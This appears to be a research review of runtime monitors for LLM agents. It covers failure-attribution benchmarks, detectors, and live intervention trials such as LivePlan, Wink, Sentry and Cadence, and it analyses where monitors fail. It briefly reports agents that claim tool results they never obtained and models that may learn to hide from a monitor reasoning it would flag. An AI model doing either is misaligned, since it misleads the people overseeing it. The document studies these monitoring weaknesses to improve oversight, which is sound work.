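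An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the faulty state. Usually the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same loop recurred in a different form. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a rule about when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

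The study includes only failed runs, so its percentages can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. If an agent notices such evidence and corrects itself, the run will probably succeed and be left out of the sample. The study also can't show how many successful runs contain apparent contradictions, which would set off false alarms in a monitor that checks for them.

Rahman and colleagues included runs in which agents recovered from a first mistake and solved the task, which they did 30.5% of the time. In software tasks the recovery rate was 72%, because failing tests exposed errors that the agents' reasoning had missed. In computer-use tasks, which gave less feedback, it was 19%. The researchers call these differences directional because the samples for each type of task are smaller.

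### Naming the responsible step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The best automatic method correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the step with the decisive error in 14.2%.

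Accuracy has since risen a good deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the exact faulty step 52.7% of the time with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and came within three steps 71.7% of the time. The method first maps which earlier results each step uses. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and where it went, and asks a model which correction would have saved the run. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, left a film out of a comparison at step 16, and reported five shared films instead of six at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

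DeFA reads the finished run, so it can use the wrong answer at step 19 to find the slip at step 16. A runtime monitor would have to catch the slip without seeing that answer. Accuracy is also lower on long runs than on average. The best configuration of *FALAT* (2026), another method that searches along dependencies, identified the right step in 46.0% of the short runs in Who&When and 29.1% of the longer ones.

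Some of the labels on those longer runs are doubtful. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 had ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinating one for 21 of those 25 failures, so a method can score well on those runs by blaming an agent for a crash.

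The strongest general models did worse at finding faults in single agents' runs on longer technical tasks than DeFA's figures might suggest. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software tasks, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 did best on computer-use tasks, at 32.3%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake about half the time. All six models predate the strongest ones of late 2026.

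Detection scores in the same study are much higher, but a detector that flags every run would score almost as well. F1, the usual summary score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Of the 721 computer-use runs, 541 had failed, so flagging every run would give an F1 of 85.7%, and the best model reached 88.2%. On the software tasks, flagging every run would give 67.5%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 69.9%. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 55% of the successful runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of them but missed 68% of the failures, so either model would be hard to use as a monitor that stops runs.

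Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on labelled failures, and it located first mistakes better than much larger general models. When Scout chose among several finished attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. However, choosing among finished attempts is safer than interrupting one, because a wrong choice can't derail an agent that was doing well.

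### Faults that researchers plant

Labelling real failures is slow, so many researchers take successful runs and add errors to them. Liu and colleagues built TrajBench, the dataset for their detector TrajAD, this way. They chose a step in a successful run, usually in the middle, and altered it. They might replace the reasoning with a flawed argument, call the wrong tool, insert a pointless loop, or announce that the task was finished and have the agent continue anyway. A language model then wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the error. The researchers had chosen the faulty step, so they knew the label without reading the run. TrajBench has 63,484 runs, half of which have no errors.

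General models without special training caught at most 69.6% of the faulty runs and located fewer than 10% of the faults. TrajAD, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on TrajBench, caught 82.5% of the runs and located 53.75% of the faults. A fault counted as located only if the model gave the right step number and roughly the right quotation, because models had often guessed the number without identifying the error. The largest general model in the comparison had 8 billion parameters, so the gap is weak evidence about frontier models.

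TrajAD was also worse at locating faults in unfamiliar kinds of tasks. When the researchers left tasks in simulated physical environments out of its training, it detected faults in those tasks almost as well as a version trained on them, but it located only 38.25% of the faults, while the other version located 52.54%.

A planted fault can differ from a real one in ways unrelated to the mistake itself. In TrajBench, a language model wrote everything after the altered step, while the runs without faults kept their original text. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the change in writing style instead of the fault. Human reviewers agreed with the label for the faulty step in 94.5% of a sample of runs, which supports the labels but does not show that the planted faults resemble those agents make on their own.

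*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a data set with 12,326 failed runs, each produced by injecting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. This method firmly establishes which error caused the failure, but it also seems to make the fault much easier to find. Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the whole record in a single prompt, and it located 17.9% of faults in the original Who&When and 69.7% in a sample from Who&When Pro.

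In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without comparing it to other steps. The classifier found the planted fault in all 311 runs of one agent system in Who&When Pro and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read the full record, found the fault in 58.8% of the first system's runs. In 310 of those 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the fault. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the fault.

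Xu and Gao also compared planted and natural faults in AFTraj. This test resembles runtime use because the detector receives the run one turn at a time and must identify the faulty turn in its first alarm.

| Detector | Planted faults located (108 runs) | Natural faults located (55 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads only the current turn's words | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% |
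| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

Both trained classifiers did far worse on natural faults than on planted ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better. Task type may explain some of this, since every coding failure in the test was planted and most failures in tool-use tasks were natural. In the tool-use tasks alone, the gaps were much smaller and could have been due to chance. Still, a developer who tested monitors only on the planted faults would choose the probe, even though a language model did better on the natural ones.

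A detector's accuracy can also depend on the software that runs the agent. The trained locator in *RecordRoute* (2026) named the right step in 82.0% of runs on types of task it had not seen. On agent frameworks it had not seen, it was right in 49.0% of runs, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always naming the last step. A shop that moved its refund agent to a new framework would have to test its monitor again.

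Early warning on natural runs is harder still. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored detectors on partial records from software tasks and from tau-bench, a set of conversations between a service agent and a simulated customer. Averaged over four points in the run, the AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 on the software tasks but only from 0.54 to 0.65 on tau-bench. The researchers also planted faults in some runs but gave those results no weight as evidence. In one set, a check for the mark left by the editing that planted the faults found every one.

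### A monitor that withholds answers

A monitor can appear to reduce errors just by stopping many runs. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a purely rule-based monitor that withholds the agent's answer after a second failed tool call, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. A GPT-4o-mini agent did 600 tasks with simulated tools such as calendars and medical records, once with the monitor and once without. The share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% without the monitor to 32.8% with it.

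However, the monitor had withheld 33.5% of the answers. A monitor that withheld every answer would cut wrong answers to zero, so a fall in wrong answers doesn't show that the monitor can recognise them. The fair comparison is with a monitor that withholds the same number at random. Random choice would remove a third of the wrong answers along with a third of the right ones, leaving

55.8% × (1 − 0.335) ≈ 37.1%.

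So only about 4 of the 23 points came from the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold. The monitor beats withholding answers at random only if the answers it withholds are wrong more often than answers in general.

Even those 4 points depended on unreliable labels. The original scoring compared each answer with a stored reference, but many references only described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai"). Gurram then wrote a program that recomputes what the tools should have returned and checks the agent's calls and figures against the results. The program could score 475 of the tasks. Without the monitor, the agent got 331 of them wrong, or 70%.

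| | Withheld by the monitor | Expected if withheld at random |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks withheld | 186 | 186 |
| Wrong in the run without the monitor | 100 (54%) | 130 (70%) |
| Right in the run without the monitor | 86 | 56 |

On this evidence, the monitor did worse than chance. The comparison is indirect, because it uses answers from a separate run without the monitor in place of the ones the monitor withheld, and two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini differ on about 15% of labels. The result therefore doesn't show that the monitor favours wrong answers, but it removes the evidence that the monitor could recognise them.

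Under the original labels, answers that the monitor withheld because of failed calls were wrong 85% of the time, compared with 24% for those it withheld because of an unsupported number. The second figure was low partly because the rule wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers. Once the agent was told how to format its calls, the failed-call rule fired less often, on only 2.7% of runs.

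Neither rule addresses the kind of mistake in the refund run. In another experiment, Gurram replaced one value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as a different city or patient. Where the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The failed-call rule fired on 3.2% of runs with an altered call and on 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. In the refund run, account 4417 is also valid, so the search, the order look-up and the payment all succeed.

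### Reading the agent's reasoning

Monitors can locate far more faults when they have access to the agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed that reasoning from 311 runs, the share of faults that GPT-4.1 located fell from 58.8% to 15.1%. Claude Sonnet 5's share fell from 57.2% to 15.1%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 56.3% to 10.6%.

The design of that test probably exaggerates the benefit. Each planted fault came from an instruction added to the agent's prompt, and the agent then often wrote the mistake out in its reasoning. In one run it said a book was ready to be placed before it had found one. In the second agent system, the single-step classifier still found 72.1% of faults without the reasoning, against 95.2% with the reasoning alone, so the rest of the record was much more informative there than in the first system.

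Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, by contrast, did worse when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. Reading the agent's reasoning probably helps a monitor most with mistakes the agent states openly and least with unauthorised actions the agent tries to justify.

An agent's reasoning is least useful to a monitor when the agent doesn't know it is wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In the other runs, the agent doesn't acknowledge the mistake in its reasoning, so the monitor has to check that reasoning against the tool results.

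An agent's writing may also not match its actions. Wang and colleagues recorded a mismatch between reasoning and action in 43 of their 95 failures. In Gurram's tests, some agents reported tool results without having called any tool. A rule-based count found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was the test software, which accepted a final answer written in the same response as a tool call and ended the run before the call could execute. A monitor that read only the agent's account could easily accept such a result as real, but a check for a matching tool call would expose it.

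Finally, the monitor may not get the full reasoning. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* needs the raw text as the model writes it, so Wang and colleagues exclude closed services that return only a summary or the final answer. Training can also make the raw text less useful, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out the parts that a monitor would flag.

### The continuation that nobody recorded

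A recorded run shows only what happened when no monitor stepped in. Even if a detector correctly identifies step 3 of the refund run as the fault, the recording cannot show whether interrupting the agent would have helped, because it does not include what the agent would have done afterward.

For the same reason, recorded runs can only provide estimates of how many failures a monitor would have prevented. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have caught 74% of the failures they studied, but they did not rerun the agents with such a judge. One critic model scored an AUROC of 0.94 on recorded runs but lowered an agent's success rate when it intervened. In recorded tests, a model also usually judges runs produced by other models, and it can score higher on those than on its own actions. To measure the effect of intervening, researchers have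 to run the same tasks with and without the monitor and compare success rates.

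## Live trials of intervention: does stepping in improve the outcome?

Live trials, which compare an agent's success with and without a monitor, have so far had mixed results. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) took a monitor that had scored well on recorded runs and attached it to three agents, one of which then failed far more often. In other trials from the same year, monitors raised agents' success rates by about 5 to 25 percentage points.

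### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose that an agent working alone fails on a share *p* of its tasks. With a monitor attached, it recovers a share *r* of those failures, but it also loses a share *d* of the tasks it would have solved. Recoveries add *pr* to the success rate and disruptions subtract (1 − *p*)*d*, so

change in success = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

The monitor helps when *pr* is larger than (1 − *p*)*d*. Adding *pd* to both sides gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so the condition is

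*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

Intervention can lower the success rate of an agent that rarely fails, because most of the runs a monitor could interrupt would have succeeded. Consider a monitor with a recovery rate of 20% (the share of failing runs it saves) and a disruption rate of 10% (the share of successful runs it spoils). It improves the success rate only if the agent fails more than 33% of the time without it. For an agent that fails half the time, the monitor adds 5 points to the success rate. For one that fails 20% of the time, it subtracts 4 points.

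Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates on 50 to 100 tasks before switching a monitor on. Their example is the small model Qwen-3-8B in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. In a pilot on 50 tasks the agent failed 89% of the time, with *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%. The threshold is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, and the expected change is

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045,

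a gain of 4.5 points. The measured gain in the pilot was 4.7 points, but this agreement is no evidence for the formula, which only counts outcomes and always holds for the tasks that supplied the rates. The real test is whether the rates carry over to other tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, the same kind of intervention gained 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on the version. The pilot got the direction right and overestimated the size.

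A pilot of this size also gives imprecise estimates when the agent rarely succeeds. The published rates are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks and 16 successes, 9 of which the monitor disrupted. The true disruption rate could therefore be from about a third to three quarters, so the pilot can't rule out a threshold above 89%.

Chance also inflates both rates. Agents often solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so even a monitor that never stepped in would appear to cause some recoveries and some disruptions. On average, recoveries and disruptions would be equally common, and the threshold computed from them would equal *p*. The net change in success is therefore more trustworthy than either rate.

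### A critic with an AUROC of 0.94

The monitor in *The Intervention Paradox* was a critic, a model that predicts whether a run will fail. The researchers trained it from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on 7,636 steps from recorded runs, each labelled with the run's final outcome. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. In live use, it intervened when its predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, at most three times in a run of up to 15 actions.

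The trial compared two interventions. Rollback undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. A warning left the action in place and sent the agent a general message that it might lead to failure. The researchers tested four versions, running each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities calibrated to match observed failure rates more closely.

The benchmark tasks were the 202 ALFWorld chores, 30 research problems from GAIA, and 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents.

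| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
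| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on HotPotQA even with rollback, the less harmful intervention. The other two agents' losses on GAIA could be due to chance, since a trial with 30 tasks can reliably detect only changes of at least about 12 points. The best result was a 2.8-point gain for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, using the warning with raw probabilities. Its p-value was 0.014, but it was the best of four versions, and the trial could reliably detect only changes of at least about 4 points. The researchers treat this gain as an indication of direction.

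They also calculated what a perfect critic would achieve by stepping in only on runs that would otherwise fail. Such a critic causes no disruptions, so its gain is *pr*. For rollback on HotPotQA, this came to 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Subtracting the actual result from this ceiling gives the cost of disruption, and from that the rates for each agent:

| Agent on HotPotQA | *p* | *r* | *d* | Threshold |
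|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 11% | 47% | 81% |

All three agents' failure rates were below their required thresholds. MiniMax-M2.1 recovered somewhat less often than GLM-4.7, but it lost about five times as large a share of the tasks it could solve alone.

The ceiling applies only to this form of rollback. A more useful correction would raise both *r* and the ceiling. Still, always choosing the better of two finished runs would have gained more for every agent, between 6.7 and 11 points.

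All the disruptions occurred in runs where the agent alone would have answered correctly within its first two steps. On a question about which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen-3-8B had the answer, but the critic interrupted it, so it began a search. The critic interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Among MiniMax-M2.1's HotPotQA runs, the share with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. That increase is larger than the whole 26-point fall, so a larger step budget, or a rule that reserves the last step for an answer, might have prevented much of the damage.

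The title's paradox depends on the critic being accurate, but the critic does not seem to have been accurate in live use. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B solved 58 alone. With the critic, 78 of the 100 runs had at least three interventions, so at least 36 of the tasks the agent could solve alone were interrupted three or more times. Stricter thresholds did not help. Success was 54% with a threshold of 0.7 and 48% with 0.9, compared with 57% without the critic.

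Success was 51% with the critic and 49% when the software interrupted equally often at random, which supports the same conclusion. The trial shows that a high AUROC on recorded steps does not make a monitor safe to switch on. It is much weaker evidence about a monitor that does not interrupt runs that are going well.

### LivePlan: rules decide when, a stronger model decides what

The rules that trigger LivePlan, the coding monitor from Liu and colleagues, use two summaries of the run. The first is a graph with a point for each distinct action and arrows showing the order in which the agent took them. If the agent repeats a search, an arrow leads back to an existing point, and a loop appears as a circle. The second is a list of the phases the agent has gone through: finding the fault, reproducing it, patching the code and validating the patch.

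The monitor blocks the next action when it detects certain signals, including patching before finding the fault, finishing without a patch, submitting without validation, and looping through the same steps. Other signals, such as a single repeated action or seven steps in a row in one phase, may be legitimate, so the monitor allows the action and advises the agent afterwards. The limit of seven came from unaided runs, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent solved the task and 7.61 when it did not.

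The adviser is a separate model. It reads the reported bug, its previous advice, the steps the agent has taken since then, and a prewritten message for the signal that fired. It then recommends a next step and leaves the rest of the plan to the agent. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 advised the older MiniMax-M2.5.

The main test used the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. Two reduced versions of LivePlan tested its parts separately. One kept the rules but sent only stock messages, and the other dropped the rules and called the adviser every five steps.

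| Success on SWE-bench Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 21.76% | 13.17% | 52.5% |
| Rules with fixed advice | 25.00% | 18.94% | 54.17% |
| Adviser every five steps | 28.79% | 26.14% | 54.54% |
| LivePlan | 34.09% | 28.41% | 57.95% |

LivePlan also helped an agent that seldom failed, raising MiniMax-M2.5 from 74.2% to 79.2% on the easier SWE-bench Verified. Among the runs in which LivePlan stepped in, 28 failures became successes and 7 successes became failures. The agent alone failed 129 tasks and solved 371, so the recovery rate *r* is about 22% and *d* is about 2%, which puts the threshold near 8%. The recovery rate is not much higher than the 18% for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, so LivePlan's main advantage is that it spoiled very few runs.

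The pattern was the same for DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Pro. The adviser on a fixed schedule saved 35 tasks and spoiled 16, while LivePlan saved 33 and spoiled 2. Fixed advice saved 25 and spoiled 16.

Chance could account for much of that difference. DeepSeek-V3 solved 57 tasks alone, but only 44 of those were tasks on which two unaided runs agreed. The other 13 or so were tasks where the agent's result varied even without a monitor. The 16 spoiled runs under the fixed schedule may be little more than this variation, and LivePlan's 2 may be partly luck.

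When Liu and colleagues restricted the comparison to tasks with stable results, LivePlan still gained 7.2 points for DeepSeek-V3, 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 for MiniMax-M2.5. Its lead over the fixed-schedule adviser shrank to 7, 1 and 5 tasks respectively. The evidence that advice helped these agents is therefore much stronger than the evidence that LivePlan's rules choose the best moments to give it.

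Each adviser was also stronger than the agent it advised, which the researchers consider necessary for useful advice. In one run the adviser named all five parts of the correct repair, so some of the gain may simply be the stronger model solving the problem. The trial did not test the adviser working alone, which would show how much of the gain this explains. A developer's choice may depend mainly on price. LivePlan raised DeepSeek-V3's average cost per task from $0.05 to $0.15, and $0.04 of that paid for the adviser.

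### Wink: a trial with engineers at Meta

Benchmarks don't show whether a monitor helps people in their ordinary work. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested one on a coding assistant that thousands of developers use at Meta. They began with runs that users had marked with a "dislike" and sorted the problems into three classes: specification drift (ignored instructions and unrequested changes), reasoning problems (mainly loops), and tool-call failures (repeated calls with wrong arguments or to tools that don't exist).

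Language-model classifiers then checked about 42,800 runs from five weeks of normal use for these problems and found at least one in 29.2% of them. Ignored instructions appeared in 16% of runs, tool-call failures in 14%, unrequested changes in 6.6% and loops in 5.2%. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs against 18.7%) but looped more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

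Wink reads the run at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. When it finds a problem, it adds guidance to the conversation at the next opportunity, in a reminder that the user doesn't see. In some runs the agent had already corrected itself by the time the guidance arrived.

For 15 days, Meta switched Wink on for half the traffic and left it off for the other half.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
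|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent working time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

These are relative changes, averaged over all sessions. Wink left many sessions alone, so its effect on those it interrupted was presumably larger. The reduction in engineers' interventions is the most useful result, because it reflects what users did and doesn't depend on another model's judgement. However, the trial did not measure whether the finished work was correct, so engineers may have stepped in less because the agent made fewer mistakes or because they noticed fewer of them.

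The paper's most prominent figure, a 90% recovery rate, measures something different from *r*. A language model read up to 15 steps after each intervention and judged whether the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress. It counted 90.9% of runs with one intervention as recovered, and 79.1% of runs with several. A run may have only one intervention because Wink found nothing further to correct, so the higher figure partly reflects how the runs were grouped. Some agents would also have recovered without guidance, and the paper had no matching unguided group to show how many.

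A separate test compared runs in which Wink gave guidance after its checks with runs in which it checked silently. Wink found problems at 15.1% of checks with guidance and 18.6% without, a reduction of about a fifth. The reported p-value is valid only if the checks are independent, but several came from the same run, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

### AgentTether: help on the second attempt

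AgentTether diagnoses a failed run, then guides the next attempt and can supervise it. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 261 customer-service tasks from tau-bench. Qwen3.7-max had failed 123 of them, and each method had up to three more attempts at those 123.

| | All failed tasks (123) | Banking tasks (83) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple retries | 53 solved | 22 solved |
| Diagnosis before each retry | 74 solved | 39 solved |
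| Diagnosis and live supervision | 85 solved | 49 solved |

Without a control, this result would be misleading, because retries with no advice solved 43% of the failed tasks (first row). The last two rows differ only in the live supervision. With supervision, the agent solved 13 banking tasks that it failed with diagnosis alone, and failed 3 that it had solved with diagnosis alone (p = 0.021). Supervision gained one retail task and lost none, and it gained two airline tasks and lost two.

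Tasks lost under supervision averaged 29.3 interventions each, compared with 11.3 for the banking tasks that supervision saved. The extra interventions may have contributed to the failures, but an agent in trouble also sets off more alarms. The records suggest that supervision did some harm when repeated warnings about an action the task required led the agent to make new plans instead of carrying it out.

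Every task in the test had already failed, so *p* is 1 and the disruption term in the formula disappears. The test therefore cannot show what AgentTether would do to runs that were going well. The test also depends on someone knowing when a run has failed. In the refund example the run looked finished, so nothing would have started the repair.

### Sentry: the same model as agent and monitor

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for both the agent and its monitor. The monitor reads the last five cycles of reasoning, action and result. If an action has an invalid format, the monitor prompts the agent to rewrite it. If the agent is stuck or its claims do not match the results, the monitor sends a diagnosis with up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. Ten steps later, without access to the task's score, it checks whether the problem has stopped and stores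 a new lesson only if it has.

The agent's average score on WebShop, a simulated online store, rose from 0.170 to 0.468. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the share of passed checks rose from 25.6% to 38.5%. On 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Lite, success rose from 20% to 30%. When a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, filled both roles, the WebShop score rose from 0.192 to 0.531.

The study also includes the best-controlled test of whether advice helps. At 200 points where Sentry had decided to advise, the researchers copied the agent's state and continued the run twice, once with the advice and once without. The problem stopped in 60.5% of the runs with advice and 33.5% of the runs without. The final score was better with advice in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and the same in 101. Both runs in each pair had the same history, so earlier events can't explain the difference, and chance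 alone would almost never produce a split of 74 to 25.

A monitor can thus help an agent built on the same model, at least with problems that are visible in the record. A model may recognise that it is repeating a search even when it doesn't know what to do next. That doesn't mean the monitor would notice a wrong assumption it shares with the agent, such as that account 4417 is the right one.

### Cadence: advice or a second try

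*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of the same name for coding agents, which uses a language model both to judge the run and to write advice. At each inspection, the monitor reads the recent steps and the action the agent is about to take. If the run looks sound, the monitor lets the action go ahead and gives the agent some advice for the steps ahead. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the action and the agent has to choose again. The first inspection comes at step 5. The gap between inspections grows by two steps each time the run looks sound, up to 20, and returns to five after a discarded action.

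With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor, success on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite rose from 17.0% to 42.3% in one agent framework and from 24.0% to 39.7% in another. Two experts judged that intervention was critical in 112 of the 246 solved runs. Reasoning errors, including repairs in the wrong part of the code, made up 72% of the mistakes corrected in those runs. Reasoning errors resemble the refund error more than loops do. In one task, the agent had added correct logic to one of two deletion routines in Django, a web framework, but the reported bug involved the other. The monitor detected the mistake when the agent was about to submit, discarded the submission and directed the agent to the right routine.

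A preliminary study in the same paper provides a rough check on the disruption rate. The agent, using GPT-5-mini, solved 145 of the 300 tasks alone. With a simple monitor that gave advice every three steps, it solved 24% of the 155 tasks it had failed and still solved at least 88% of the 145. A failure rate *p* of 52% and a disruption rate *d* of at most 12% give a gain of at least 6.7 points. Cadence gained 4.7 points with the same agent and monitor models. The simpler monitor therefore did at least as well, though it used more tokens.

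### Why the results differ

The trials differ in what triggers an intervention, how specific the advice is, how strong the adviser is, how well the agent responds to correction, and what the task is. Most papers being compared differ in all five, but some ablations, in which researchers change one part of a system and keep the rest the same, separate the effects of these factors.

Ablation results conflict on whether a monitor should check that the agent needs help before advising it. When Ji and colleagues removed this check, so that the agent received guidance at every scheduled point, the WebShop score fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent scored alone. Cadence, by contrast, gives some advice at every inspection and still produced large gains. Its success rate was 42.3% with an adaptive inspection schedule and 42.0% with an inspection every five steps, though the adaptive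 schedule used fewer tokens. Inspecting every seven steps lowered success to 33.3%.

Comparisons of rules with regular inspections also gave mixed results. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, LivePlan beat an adviser that spoke every five steps. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an agent that works through free-form shell commands, the regular adviser reached 34.0% and LivePlan 26.7%. With an agent that uses a fixed set of tools, LivePlan was ahead, 35.3% to 30.7%. LivePlan's rules depend on identifying the type of action the agent is taking, which is harder with free-form commands. Rules can also miss a failure completely. In a preliminary test, 35 of the 152 runs that failed under LivePlan never triggered a rule.

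The results may conflict because unnecessary advice does little harm when it comes from a much stronger model but a lot when it comes from a weak one. Sentry's monitor was a small model advising itself, while the Cadence monitor was far stronger than its agent. No trial varied both the trigger and the adviser's strength, so this remains a guess.

The effect of specific advice is clearer. In the Sentry experiment, only the method of picking lessons changed, while the models and the trigger stayed the same. The WebShop score was 0.33 with random lessons, 0.43 with lessons for the same broad type of failure, and 0.50 with lessons that matched the diagnosis more closely. In the LivePlan trial, tailored advice also beat stock messages by 4 to 9 points, but a strong model wrote the tailored advice, so the source of the advice differed too.

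Specific advice does harm when it is wrong. The LivePlan trial included SAGE, an earlier method in which the adviser reads a finished attempt and writes a complete new plan. Under SAGE, DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 21.8% to 18.8%. On a task that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved alone, SAGE's plan sent the agent to a file that did not exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for that file. SAGE used the same advisers as LivePlan, so a strong adviser is not enough to make the advice useful. A wrong next step is easier to abandon than a wrong plan for the whole task.

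Cadence provides the best evidence on adviser strength, because Wang and colleagues changed only the monitor's model. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 17.0% of tasks alone, 33.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the monitor, 37.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42.3% with GPT-5.2. The choice of monitor accounts for up to 9 points of a 25-point gain. Sentry's results show that a stronger adviser isn't strictly necessary, contrary to the view of Liu and colleagues, although Sentry also used lessons from earlier tasks.

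The way a monitor intervenes also matters. The success rate was 42.3% when Cadence could both advise and discard actions, 38.0% when it could only discard actions, and 35.0% when it could only advise.

Agents also differ greatly in how they respond to the same correction. *The Intervention Paradox* comes close to isolating this difference, because the same critic watched all three agents. With raw probabilities, the critic stepped in about 2.5 times per task for GLM-4.7 and 2.8 times for MiniMax-M2.1. Under rollback, GLM-4.7's success rate on HotPotQA did not change, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell by 26 points. The difference in intervention frequency is too small to explain that gap. More detailed feedback, written by the agent's own model, raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

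Many agents also fail to carry out good advice. Of 284 failed runs under Cadence, the researchers attributed 39% to agents that accepted correct guidance but only partly followed it, and 3% to agents that ignored it. They attributed the other 58% to the monitor, mainly because it misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor instructions. Agents ignored the guidance in 37% of a sample of runs that Wink failed to rescue.

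The task affects more than the failure rate, *p*. Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the time on ALFWorld. With that failure rate and the model's other rates from HotPotQA, the formula predicts a gain of almost 16 points, but the same version of rollback gained 1.1. Recovery was much rarer on ALFWorld, perhaps because the agent could not do most of the chores however often it tried.

The best moment to step in depends on the task. Early interventions caused the harm on HotPotQA, where Vasudev and colleagues advise against stepping in before the third step, but they seem to have produced the gain on ALFWorld. When the software allowed rollback only late in an ALFWorld run, Qwen-3-8B's success rate was 4.3%, lower than the 5.8% it reached alone.

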